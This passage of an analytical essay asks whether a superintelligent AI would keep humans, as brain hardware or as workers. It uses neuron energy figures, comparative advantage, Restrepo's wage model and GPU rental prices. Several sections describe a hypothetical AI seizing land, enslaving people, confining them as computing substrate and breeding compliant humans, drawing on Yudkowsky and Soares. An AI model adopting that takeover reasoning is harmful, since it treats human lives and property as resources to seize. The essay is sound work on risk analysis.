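Dividing a machine's power by its number of neurons shows how far it is from a brain. For a CL1 with 200,000 neurons,

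25 watts ÷ 200,000 = 125 microwatts per neuron.

(A microwatt is a millionth of a watt, and a nanowatt is a billionth.) A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so

20 watts ÷ 86 billion = 0.23 nanowatts per neuron.

The CL1 therefore uses about 500,000 times as much power per neuron. This comparison is a little unfair to the CL1, because its 25 watts include life support and the brain's 20 watts don't. The table adds the power used by the rest of the body, which keeps the brain alive.

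| System | Watts | Neurons | Nanowatts per neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain alone | 20 | 86 billion | 0.23 |
| Whole body | 100 | 86 billion | 1.2 |
| Person with a decent life | 320–950 | 86 billion | 3.7–11 |
| CL1 holding 800,000 neurons | 25 | 800,000 | 31,000 |
| CL1 holding 200,000 neurons | 25 | 200,000 | 125,000 |

A person uses less than a ten-thousandth as much power per neuron as a CL1 with 200,000 neurons, even counting the power used for housing, health care and schooling.

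By the same figures, 200,000 cultured neurons on 25 watts would perform roughly 6.5 million to 65 million operations per joule if they had as many synapses as those in a brain and fired as often. Nvidia's B300 sustains about 1.1 trillion, at least 17,000 times as many, so the brain's lead of 3 to 30 times over chips doesn't extend to neurons in a dish. The brain's efficiency depends on 86 billion neurons sharing one very good life-support system, but supporters of the technology often assume it applies to cultured neurons too, as Guo does in arguing that silicon would need at least a million times the brain's 20 watts.

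### Making the tissue bigger

Nearly all the CL1's power runs pumps, heating and electronics, and most of these would need little more power if the chip held twice as many cells. The relationship is the same as for batching on a chip:

power per neuron = p + F ÷ N,

where p is what a neuron itself uses, F is the power of the equipment and N is the number of neurons. At present F ÷ N accounts for almost everything. If a 25-watt machine could hold between 3 and 34 billion working neurons, it would match the B300 in operations per joule.

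Getting there means growing at least 17,000 times as much tissue, but the cells wouldn't be the main expense. Talavera and Ulmann cite costs of less than a dollar to grow an organoid of about 100,000 cells and less than a dollar a year to maintain it. The difficulty is keeping a large piece of tissue alive and in contact with the machine.

- Oxygen and nutrients soak only a fraction of a millimetre into living tissue. A brain solves this with blood vessels that run close to every neuron. Organoids have none, so the cells in the middle die as the organoid grows. Adding blood vessels is one of the subjects of *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*, a review from August 2026.
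- Waste has to come out by the same route. In some of Zhou and colleagues' cultures, people changed the fluid by hand every day.
- A thin layer of cells needs a heater, but a mass of tissue the size of a brain would give off 20 watts and overheat unless something carried the heat away. In the body, blood does that too.
- Flat electrodes reach only the neurons at the surface of an organoid. A ball of tissue has less surface for its volume as it grows, so the machine would lose touch with more and more of it.

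A flat layer avoids most of these problems. At the CL1's density of 200,000 neurons on 8 square millimetres of electrodes, 86 billion neurons would cover only about 3.4 square metres. But brains are three-dimensional partly because this lets distant neurons connect, and in a thin sheet most neurons could reach only their neighbours. The sheet would also need about 26 million electrodes to be as well connected to the outside as a CL1 is.

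Cultures don't last long either. They take about three months to prepare and work for at most six, and they vary. In Dresden, activity later became concentrated in one part of the chip, and accuracy fell. When a culture dies, whatever it learned is lost. Engineers can reuse the stimulation settings but have no way to copy one culture's connections into another, which is also one of the main disadvantages of using people.

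### Whether an AI would still need people

The gap in power per neuron gives defenders of step 4 a reasonable argument. The human body is the only life-support system that has ever run billions of human neurons at the brain's efficiency. It grows blood vessels throughout the tissue, repairs itself, lasts for decades and runs on 100 watts. On this view, the rest of the person helps make the brain efficient, and an AI that wanted brain-like efficiency soon could not get it anywhere else.

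But an AI could benefit from that efficiency only if it could already read and set the connections inside a living brain (step 2). An AI with that ability could probably also grow blood vessels through a block of tissue and remove its heat. Every mammal's body already does both, whereas there is no natural example of a program being installed in someone's cortex.

Purpose-grown tissue would also be easier to use. A CL1 has roughly one electrode for every 3,300 neurons, while a typical research implant has one for every 860 million neurons in the brain. An AI could grow the tissue around electrodes instead of working through a skull. It could leave out the circuits for breathing, walking and recognising faces, and no person's memories or habits would get in the way. Unlike a person, the tissue would need no schooling or housing and couldn't refuse to work.

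The neurons might not need to be human. In the Pong experiment, mouse neurons were ready after about 10 days and human ones after about 80, and the human cultures performed only slightly better. If human cells turned out to be better, a frozen sample would be enough to keep making them. Zhou and colleagues stored their cells in liquid nitrogen until they needed them.

Current technology therefore supports step 4 as long as engineering stays roughly where it is, but during that time nobody can run an AI's programs on a person's brain either. By the time an AI could make good use of brains, it could probably grow the neurons it needed without the people. If non-biological hardware kept improving, it might never have a use for neurons of any kind.

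### Whether the tissue could suffer

Replacing people with tissue wouldn't necessarily remove the moral problem. Kagan and colleagues described their Pong-playing cultures as sentient, meaning only that the cells responded to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. This definition doesn't imply that the cells felt anything. Kagan told Scientific American that asking whether the cells like a game is like asking whether a computer likes the rewards in its learning algorithm.

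Talavera and Ulmann report that, according to most research, today's organoids are too simple to be conscious. The main exception is integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how far a system combines information into a whole. Under this theory, organoids would have a small amount of consciousness, but other researchers think the theory is mistaken. Papers such as *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* and *Playing Brains* discuss organoid consciousness, but nobody knows how large or organised tissue would have to be to feel pain. An AI that used such tissue would want it bigger, longer-lived and better connected, and each of those changes would make the tissue more like a brain that can suffer.

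## Whether a less efficient human would still be worth keeping, and on what terms

Companies often keep old machines running beside new ones because the old ones are already paid for, and an AI might treat people the same way. It would have spent nothing on raising the roughly eight billion people who already exist. Factories can make only so many accelerators a year, and as long as computing power is scarce, even an inferior processor or worker adds capacity.

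This is the best remaining case for keeping humans if machines turn out to be better at everything. It also bears on step 5 of the argument, the claim that an AI that found people useful would keep them alive and in a condition they would accept.

### How a worse partner can be worth having

The economist David Ricardo explained in 1817 why a country can gain from trading with one that is worse at producing everything. The weaker country only needs a comparative advantage, meaning it is less far behind at one task than at others.

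Suppose an AI needs people or machines to design circuits and to sort crates of parts. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Circuits designed per hour | Crates sorted per hour | Circuits given up per crate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The AI is better than the person at both designing circuits and sorting crates, but it is only twice as fast at sorting. If the person sorts 10 crates in an hour, the AI saves half an hour and can design 50 more circuits. The AI gains if the wage is worth less than 50 circuits. The person could have designed only one circuit in that hour, so they gain if the wage is worth more than one.

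Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks comparative advantage would not protect anyone from an AI, but he accepts that a more efficient producer can gain by trading with a less efficient one. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he imagines two countries that each need 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia makes both faster than Sylvania does, but trading buns for Sylvania's hot dogs still cuts Freedonia's working time from 26 hours to 25. Sylvania's falls from 50 hours to 45.

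A better machine doesn't always make the person less valuable. If the machine became ten times as fast at designing circuits, the half-hour that the person saves would be worth 500 circuits. If it became ten times as fast at sorting instead, it could sort the 10 crates in three minutes, and the person's hour would be worth only 5 circuits. The machine time that a person saves is

machine-hours saved per hour of work = person's speed ÷ machine's speed,

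using the task at which the person compares best.

### What happens when the person has to eat

The example takes the person's existence for granted. But a person needs land and energy, and an AI could use the same land and energy to run machines. Whether it gains by keeping the person depends on two quantities:

machine-hours per day from keeping the person = h × s

machine-hours per day from replacing the person = m × (24 − d).

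Here h is the hours the person works each day, and s is the machine-hours each of those hours saves. The person's resources could run m machines, each of which has to work d hours a day to offset its own construction and replacement.

In the example, s is 0.5, so someone who works eight hours a day saves 4 machine-hours. Suppose their resources could instead run one machine, which spends four hours a day on its own upkeep. Replacing the person would give the AI 20 machine-hours a day, five times as many. The person would be worth keeping only if their resources could run less than a fifth of a machine.

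The comparison gets worse for people with real figures for land use. Solar panels on the wheat field that feeds one person could run 2.6 of Nvidia's B200 accelerators. With m at 2.6 and d still at four hours, replacing the person yields 52 machine-hours a day. To match that in an eight-hour day, the person would have to save 6.5 machine-hours per hour, so they would have to be 6.5 times as fast as the machine at some task. A comparative advantage is no longer enough, and the person needs a large absolute one.

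The result is the same even though existing people don't need to be built. The formula already leaves out the resources needed to raise them, and the saving lasts only one generation.

Less efficient humans would still be worth keeping if the AI couldn't turn the resources they use into machines. An AI with plenty of land and electricity but no spare chips would gain nothing by clearing a wheat field. The people the field feeds would be worth keeping even if each of them saved only a few minutes of machine time a day.

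### Restrepo's model of wages

*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, starts from four main assumptions and works out what people would earn in an economy where computers can do every job.

1. For every kind of work there is some finite amount of computing that would do it as well as a person. He includes physical work, with computers controlling machinery, and even therapy, on the grounds that enough computing could make up for a missing human touch.
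2. The total supply of computing grows without limit.
3. Doubling all the labour and computing doubles output.
4. Markets are competitive, so workers and the owners of computers receive the value of what they add.

The amount of any kind of work that gets done is then

work = human labour + computing ÷ α,

where α is the computing needed to reproduce one unit of human work. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. His examples of bottlenecks include producing food and energy, and his examples of supplementary work include crafts and hospitality. He finds that computers end up able to do all the bottleneck work, although people may work alongside them.

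If only people did some of the bottleneck work, their fixed numbers would hold back everything else while the supply of computing kept growing. Machines would therefore do that work too, which seems to contradict Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, since it suggests that people and machines should each specialise. Restrepo compares the AI to a very large country trading with a small one. The large country makes both goods, so its own costs set the price of each.

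People's wages therefore settle at

wage = A × α,

where A is what one unit of computing is worth. People choose the task with the highest α, because that is where they save the most computing. In the example of the circuits and crates, the sorter would earn the equivalent of 50 circuits an hour, the full value of the machine time saved. The wage is an opportunity cost, so it stays above zero for as long as computing has other valuable uses. Supplementary work that nobody bothers to automate pays even less than its computing cost, since otherwise someone would automate it.

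Wages then stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, well above the 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ obtained by counting synaptic signals. At 10¹⁶ each, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second, which is 80,000 times his figure of 10²¹ for the world's computers, based on a 2023 estimate. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, and at that pace computers would match human brains in about 12 years. If computers ever reached the 10⁵⁴ operations a second that Restrepo cites as a long-run possibility, human brains would supply less than one part in 10²⁸ of the total.

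#### Why average wages could still rise

Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AI. If 1% of workers moved to a zone where nobody used AI and everyone worked as before, they would produce as much per person as they used to. If their wages outside the zone were lower than that, moving them would raise total output. In an efficient economy no such move can raise output, so wages outside must be at least as high. This applies to workers as a group, and some could still lose badly.

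Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" in *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but some work is already automated. In the past, wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power that workers no longer receive the value of what they add.

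The most important objection to step 5 is that the workers in the AI-free zone need land, energy and minerals, which the rest of the economy also wants. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if these resources are scarce. He replies that AI would help expand the supply, and that people own the land and would collect rent on it, so their total income would still rise. Thompson and colleagues mention that rare-earth minerals might stay scarce regardless.

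Restrepo's reply works only if people keep what they own. A farmer whose labour is worth almost nothing can live well by renting a field to a company for a data centre. If the company can take the field instead, the farmer has only a wage, which in the model can fall below the cost of food.

Another assumption in the model is that the customers are people. Restaurants and concerts can keep employing people because other people want to pay for them. Thompson and colleagues give professional sport as an example where computing can't replace humans, because the audience cares about human effort. An AI that spent the world's income on its own goals might have no interest in paying to watch people play sport.

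### What a brain's operations would fetch

Restrepo's formula makes it possible to put a price on a brain. Suppose an AI could run its own programs on one, and that every synaptic operation was as good as a chip's multiply-and-add. It would pay at most what the same number of operations costs on rented chips:

ceiling per hour = brain's operations per second ÷ chip's operations per second × chip's rent per hour.

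According to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), renting an Nvidia B300 cost $10.85 an hour on 28 November 2026. In the tests described earlier, a B300 sustained about 1.55 × 10¹⁵ multiply-adds a second. A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would therefore be worth at most about $7 an hour.

For comparison, the World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day at 2021 American prices. Supporting someone at that bare subsistence level from birth costs about $5 for each day of a working life from 25 to 65.

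| Brain's operations per second | Ceiling per hour | Ceiling per 16-hour day | Multiple of $5 subsistence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹³ | $0.07 | $1.12 | 0.2 |
| 10¹⁵ | $7 | $112 | 22 |
| 10¹⁷ | $700 | $11,200 | 2,200 |

The choice of rental price makes little difference. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius charges $9.50 an hour for a B300, which would lower the middle figure from $7 to about $6. EconoTimes puts the older H100 at $2.95 an hour, which would raise the middle figure to about $9 if the H100 also sustains a third of its peak speed. Prices for the same chip also vary. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions but a median of $3.53 in advertisements.

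The count of synaptic signals puts the ceiling on a brain's earnings at $0.49 to $4.90 an hour, or $8 to $78 for a 16-hour day. At late-2026 rents, a fully programmable brain would therefore earn enough for bare subsistence, though only just at the low end. This is better for the optimists than the energy figures suggest, because the price of accelerators is far above the cost of running them.

But an AI with its own factories would not pay the market rent. Renting a B300 for a year costs about $95,000, while the electricity for the chip and its supporting equipment costs about $3,100 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If electricity were the AI's only cost, the most worth spending on a brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second would fall from $112 a day to less than $4. The AI would still have to build the chips, so the true cost lies somewhere in between.

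The calculation also assumes that a living brain can be programmed. If the AI instead has to ask people to do tasks in their own way, their wage depends on how much computing a machine would need for the same tasks, however many operations their brains perform. In the conversation test described earlier, one B200 handled 512 conversations at once. At EconoTimes' price of $9.52 an hour, that is less than two cents per conversation per hour, or about 30 cents for a 16-hour day. Nobody could live on that, so a person would need to offer something that the mid-sized model in the test couldn't.

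#### How quickly the price falls

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another model reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

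If the computing cost of someone's work fell 13-fold a year, work worth $112 a day would fall below the $5 subsistence level in about 15 months, and work worth $11,200 a day would take three years. The fall may be slower. Roodman and Bye find that the cost falls 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a level of performance, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, the same declines would take about two years and five years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall each year.

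These figures apply to finished work, but the price of renting chips has followed a different pattern. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the rent for an H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then stayed almost level into early 2026. Nebius raised its B300 price by 21% in October. Most of the fall in the cost of an answer must therefore come from better models that need fewer operations and from companies accepting lower profits.

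A better algorithm makes a human accountant's work cheaper to reproduce, but it doesn't make each computing operation less valuable. If an AI could program brains freely, it could run the better algorithm on them too. A brain's value as hardware would then fall only as fast as the price of chips, while a person's value as a worker could fall much faster.

Wages may not follow these test scores. Readers of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that investors cover AI companies' losses, which lowers prices without improving the technology, and that real jobs also involve retries, checking and somebody's approval. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave some of its real work to six models, including the two that led its own capability index, and none met its standard for employees. In Restrepo's terms, α for some office work is still infinite, because no amount of computing can yet do it well enough.

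### Whether the AI would trade or take

A wage assumes that the worker can refuse to work and keep what they have. Yudkowsky objects to the comparative-advantage argument because Ricardo's arithmetic assumes that each party's labour will continue to exist. Colonists in the Americas could have traded peacefully with the people who lived there, but that didn't make trade more profitable than taking the land.

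Yudkowsky's main example is sunlight. By his figures, Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of the light if it left a gap for Earth. The same fraction of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Yudkowsky notes that Arnault doesn't give $77 to whoever asks. People might offer to work in exchange for the light, but the AI would agree only if they could produce more with it than the AI could, which Yudkowsky thinks would be odd.

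An AI that cared only about its own gain would trade if

gain from trade > value of the resources − cost of seizing them.

Both terms on the right tend to change against people as AI improves, because the AI can do more with each field or power station and can take them more easily. If the labour were worth more than the land, a strong enough AI could take the labour instead by enslaving people. Comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from an exchange, but not that the stronger one will choose to trade rather than use force.

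The most practical argument against seizing people's property is that doing so uses resources and disrupts production. Workers who expect to lose everything can destroy equipment or refuse to maintain it, and an economy works badly when nobody's property is safe. An AI might also face governments or other AIs that enforce property rights to keep their own property secure. These are good reasons for an AI to trade while people or their allies still have some power over it. They don't depend on how useful people are, but they weaken if one AI becomes much stronger than everyone else.

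One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Arnault does give to charity. Another put the total at about $100 million, over a million times the $77 in the example, which suggests that a very rich mind might well spare a little for others. But Yudkowsky had claimed only that Arnault would not spend $77 on a goal he doesn't share, so the disagreement is about whether the AI would care about people even slightly. Another commenter argued that caring slightly might still not be enough, because an AI that valued human survival at one dollar would not give up a planet worth more than that.

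Someone else suggested that sparing humanity would take few resources and would show other AIs, perhaps alien ones, that the AI can be trusted. An AI that destroyed its makers might have trouble finding partners. The reply was that other AIs might not consider humans capable of making agreements, in which case destroying humans would break no agreement and would not make them trust the AI less.

An AI would need some reason to use energy on people, but the amount required would not by itself stop an AI that wanted to keep them. Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

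### While the AI still needs workers

An AI without many robots would depend on people to mine ore, repair power lines and run chip factories. Humans would be most useful in this way, as workers rather than as a substrate.

How long this period lasts depends on whether software or hardware is scarcer. If computers are scarce, Restrepo expects a gradual change. Companies automate the jobs that need the least computing first, workers move to the others, and total wages rise throughout. If the limit is what AI software can do, the change comes in jumps. People who can do a task that no machine can do yet may earn very high wages, but they lose that premium as soon as someone automates the task.

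Software for office work is arriving faster than robots for physical work. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips made over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the best current models, or billions using cheaper ones. These agents could easily work more hours than all the knowledge workers in the United States. In their calculation, the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which people make in a few factories, limits the number of agents. Running so many agents could therefore leave an AI more dependent on the people in those factories.

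Thompson and colleagues think the transition could be slow. They report that yearly improvements in microprocessors' performance per dollar fell from 48% around the turn of the century to 8% by 2008–2013. They also cite an analysis of visual tasks that computers can already do, such as inspecting goods. It found that human workers would remain cheaper at some of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Roodman and Bye's 13-fold fall is much faster than a halving, so office work may change sooner. But workplaces that need new cameras, wiring and machinery can't benefit from a cheaper model until somebody installs that equipment.

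While an AI still depended on human technicians, it would have a reason to keep people alive and reasonably content. The technicians would need food, hospitals and roads, so the AI would have to keep most of an ordinary economy running, and angry workers could do great damage. But the same dependence would give the AI a strong incentive to build robots, and each robot would reduce what people could gain by refusing to work. Anyone who wanted lasting guarantees from the AI would have to get them early and would need some way to enforce them later.

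### Hens

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if an AI did need human bodies indefinitely, this would not go well for the people. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It*, they use the example of an AI that loves symmetry. Someone might hope that it would protect people because they are symmetrical.

There are several arguments against an AI keeping humans for their symmetry. It could rearrange the atoms of a human body into something more symmetrical. If only humans would satisfy it, it could clone the most symmetrical one or engineer better ones, and it would have no use for everyone else. Letting people live freely would also take a lot of resources, so it would probably store them in a compact place that took few resources to maintain.

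People have treated chickens roughly this way. Hens are extremely useful because nobody has found a cheaper way to make eggs, and factory farms keep them in miserable conditions because that is cheapest. Farmers have bred chickens to lay faster and grow more meat, and some chickens now have breasts too heavy for them to walk. Cattle farmers decide which animals may mate. Some companies are trying to make beef without cows, and if they succeed, far fewer cows will exist.

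The argument applies easily to people used as hardware. An AI that could use living brains would want brains that were easy to connect to and bodies that needed little food. It could cut out schooling, privacy and travel, and breed people who complained less. It would not have to intend cruelty, just as an egg company does not set out to make hens unhappy. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that pressure to improve farms comes from people who care about the chickens themselves, and an AI that only wanted computation would not care about people in that way.

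One objection is that the argument assumes an AI that always looks for the most efficient option. A less demanding AI might use the people it already had and leave them alone. Yudkowsky replies that companies make more money from AIs that persist with hard problems, so they will keep building more persistent ones. That seems right about what companies want, but an AI that persists at assigned tasks wouldn't necessarily reorganise the whole world for a small gain. If the objection holds, people have a better chance of being left alone, though again for reasons that have little to do with their usefulness.

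A second weakness is that ill-treatment isn't always the most efficient policy, since a frightened or exhausted engineer makes mistakes. But an employer's interest in good work has often failed to protect workers. Slave owners in the American South profited for generations from people they treated brutally, who did skilled work as well as field labour. Even when decent food and rest improve the work enough to benefit the user, letting people choose freely how to live is still a loss to the user.

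### Horses and bees

Hens are useful and badly treated, but horses lost most of their usefulness. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* (If Anyone Builds It) says that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, as cars and tractors took over. That figure fits countries that mechanised early. Europe has lost about 90% of its horses since 1890, but the number worldwide has fallen by only about 40%, partly because many farmers elsewhere still use them. An 80% fall in the human population would leave about 1.6 billion people.

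Horses were never the most efficient possible engines, but people bred millions of them until something cheaper came along. People in rich countries now keep most of their remaining horses because they enjoy riding, racing or owning them. If Anyone Builds It argues that an artificial horse that was cheaper and more fun would have reduced the numbers further.

Some economists reject the comparison because horses could not learn a new trade, buy shares in a car company or vote. People can do all three, and they have moved into new jobs after every earlier wave of machines. This reply is strong as long as some valuable jobs remain that AI can't do more cheaply and people's property is safe. If both conditions fail, people are in much the same economic position as horses.

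People who expect an AI to treat humans better can point to bees. Many fruit and nut growers depend on bees for pollination, and every February beekeepers truck huge numbers of hives to California's almond orchards. Beekeepers treat their colonies for parasites, feed them when flowers are scarce and complain when neighbours spray pesticides. They would have reason to do this without any affection for bees, because growers have no cheaper way to pollinate an orchard and a bee can do the job only if it is healthy and free to fly.

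Usefulness gives even bees only limited protection. Beekeepers protect the colony, not the individual bee. American beekeepers often lose a third or more of their colonies in a year, then replace them by splitting the survivors. Wild bees also pollinate crops, but they get much less help because nobody rents them out. By analogy, an AI might look after its human workforce as a whole while caring very little about any one person, or about people it had no job for.

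The bee analogy fits people whose work the AI can't get elsewhere and who do it well only if they are healthy and fairly free. Doctors, engineers and maintenance crews might be in that position during the transition. The analogy is a much weaker fit for people used as hardware. Someone whose brain is running another program, or whose cells are storing a file, doesn't need to go anywhere or decide anything, so an AI could confine them without losing output. The main exception would be a brain that stayed healthy only while its owner lived something like a normal life. Even then, a simulated life might take fewer resources than a real one.

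A human used as a substrate would be more like the hen while the AI still needed living bodies, and more like the horse afterward. A worker treated like the bee could also end up like the horse within a few years, because the AI would have a reason to look after them only until a machine could do the job for less than their upkeep.
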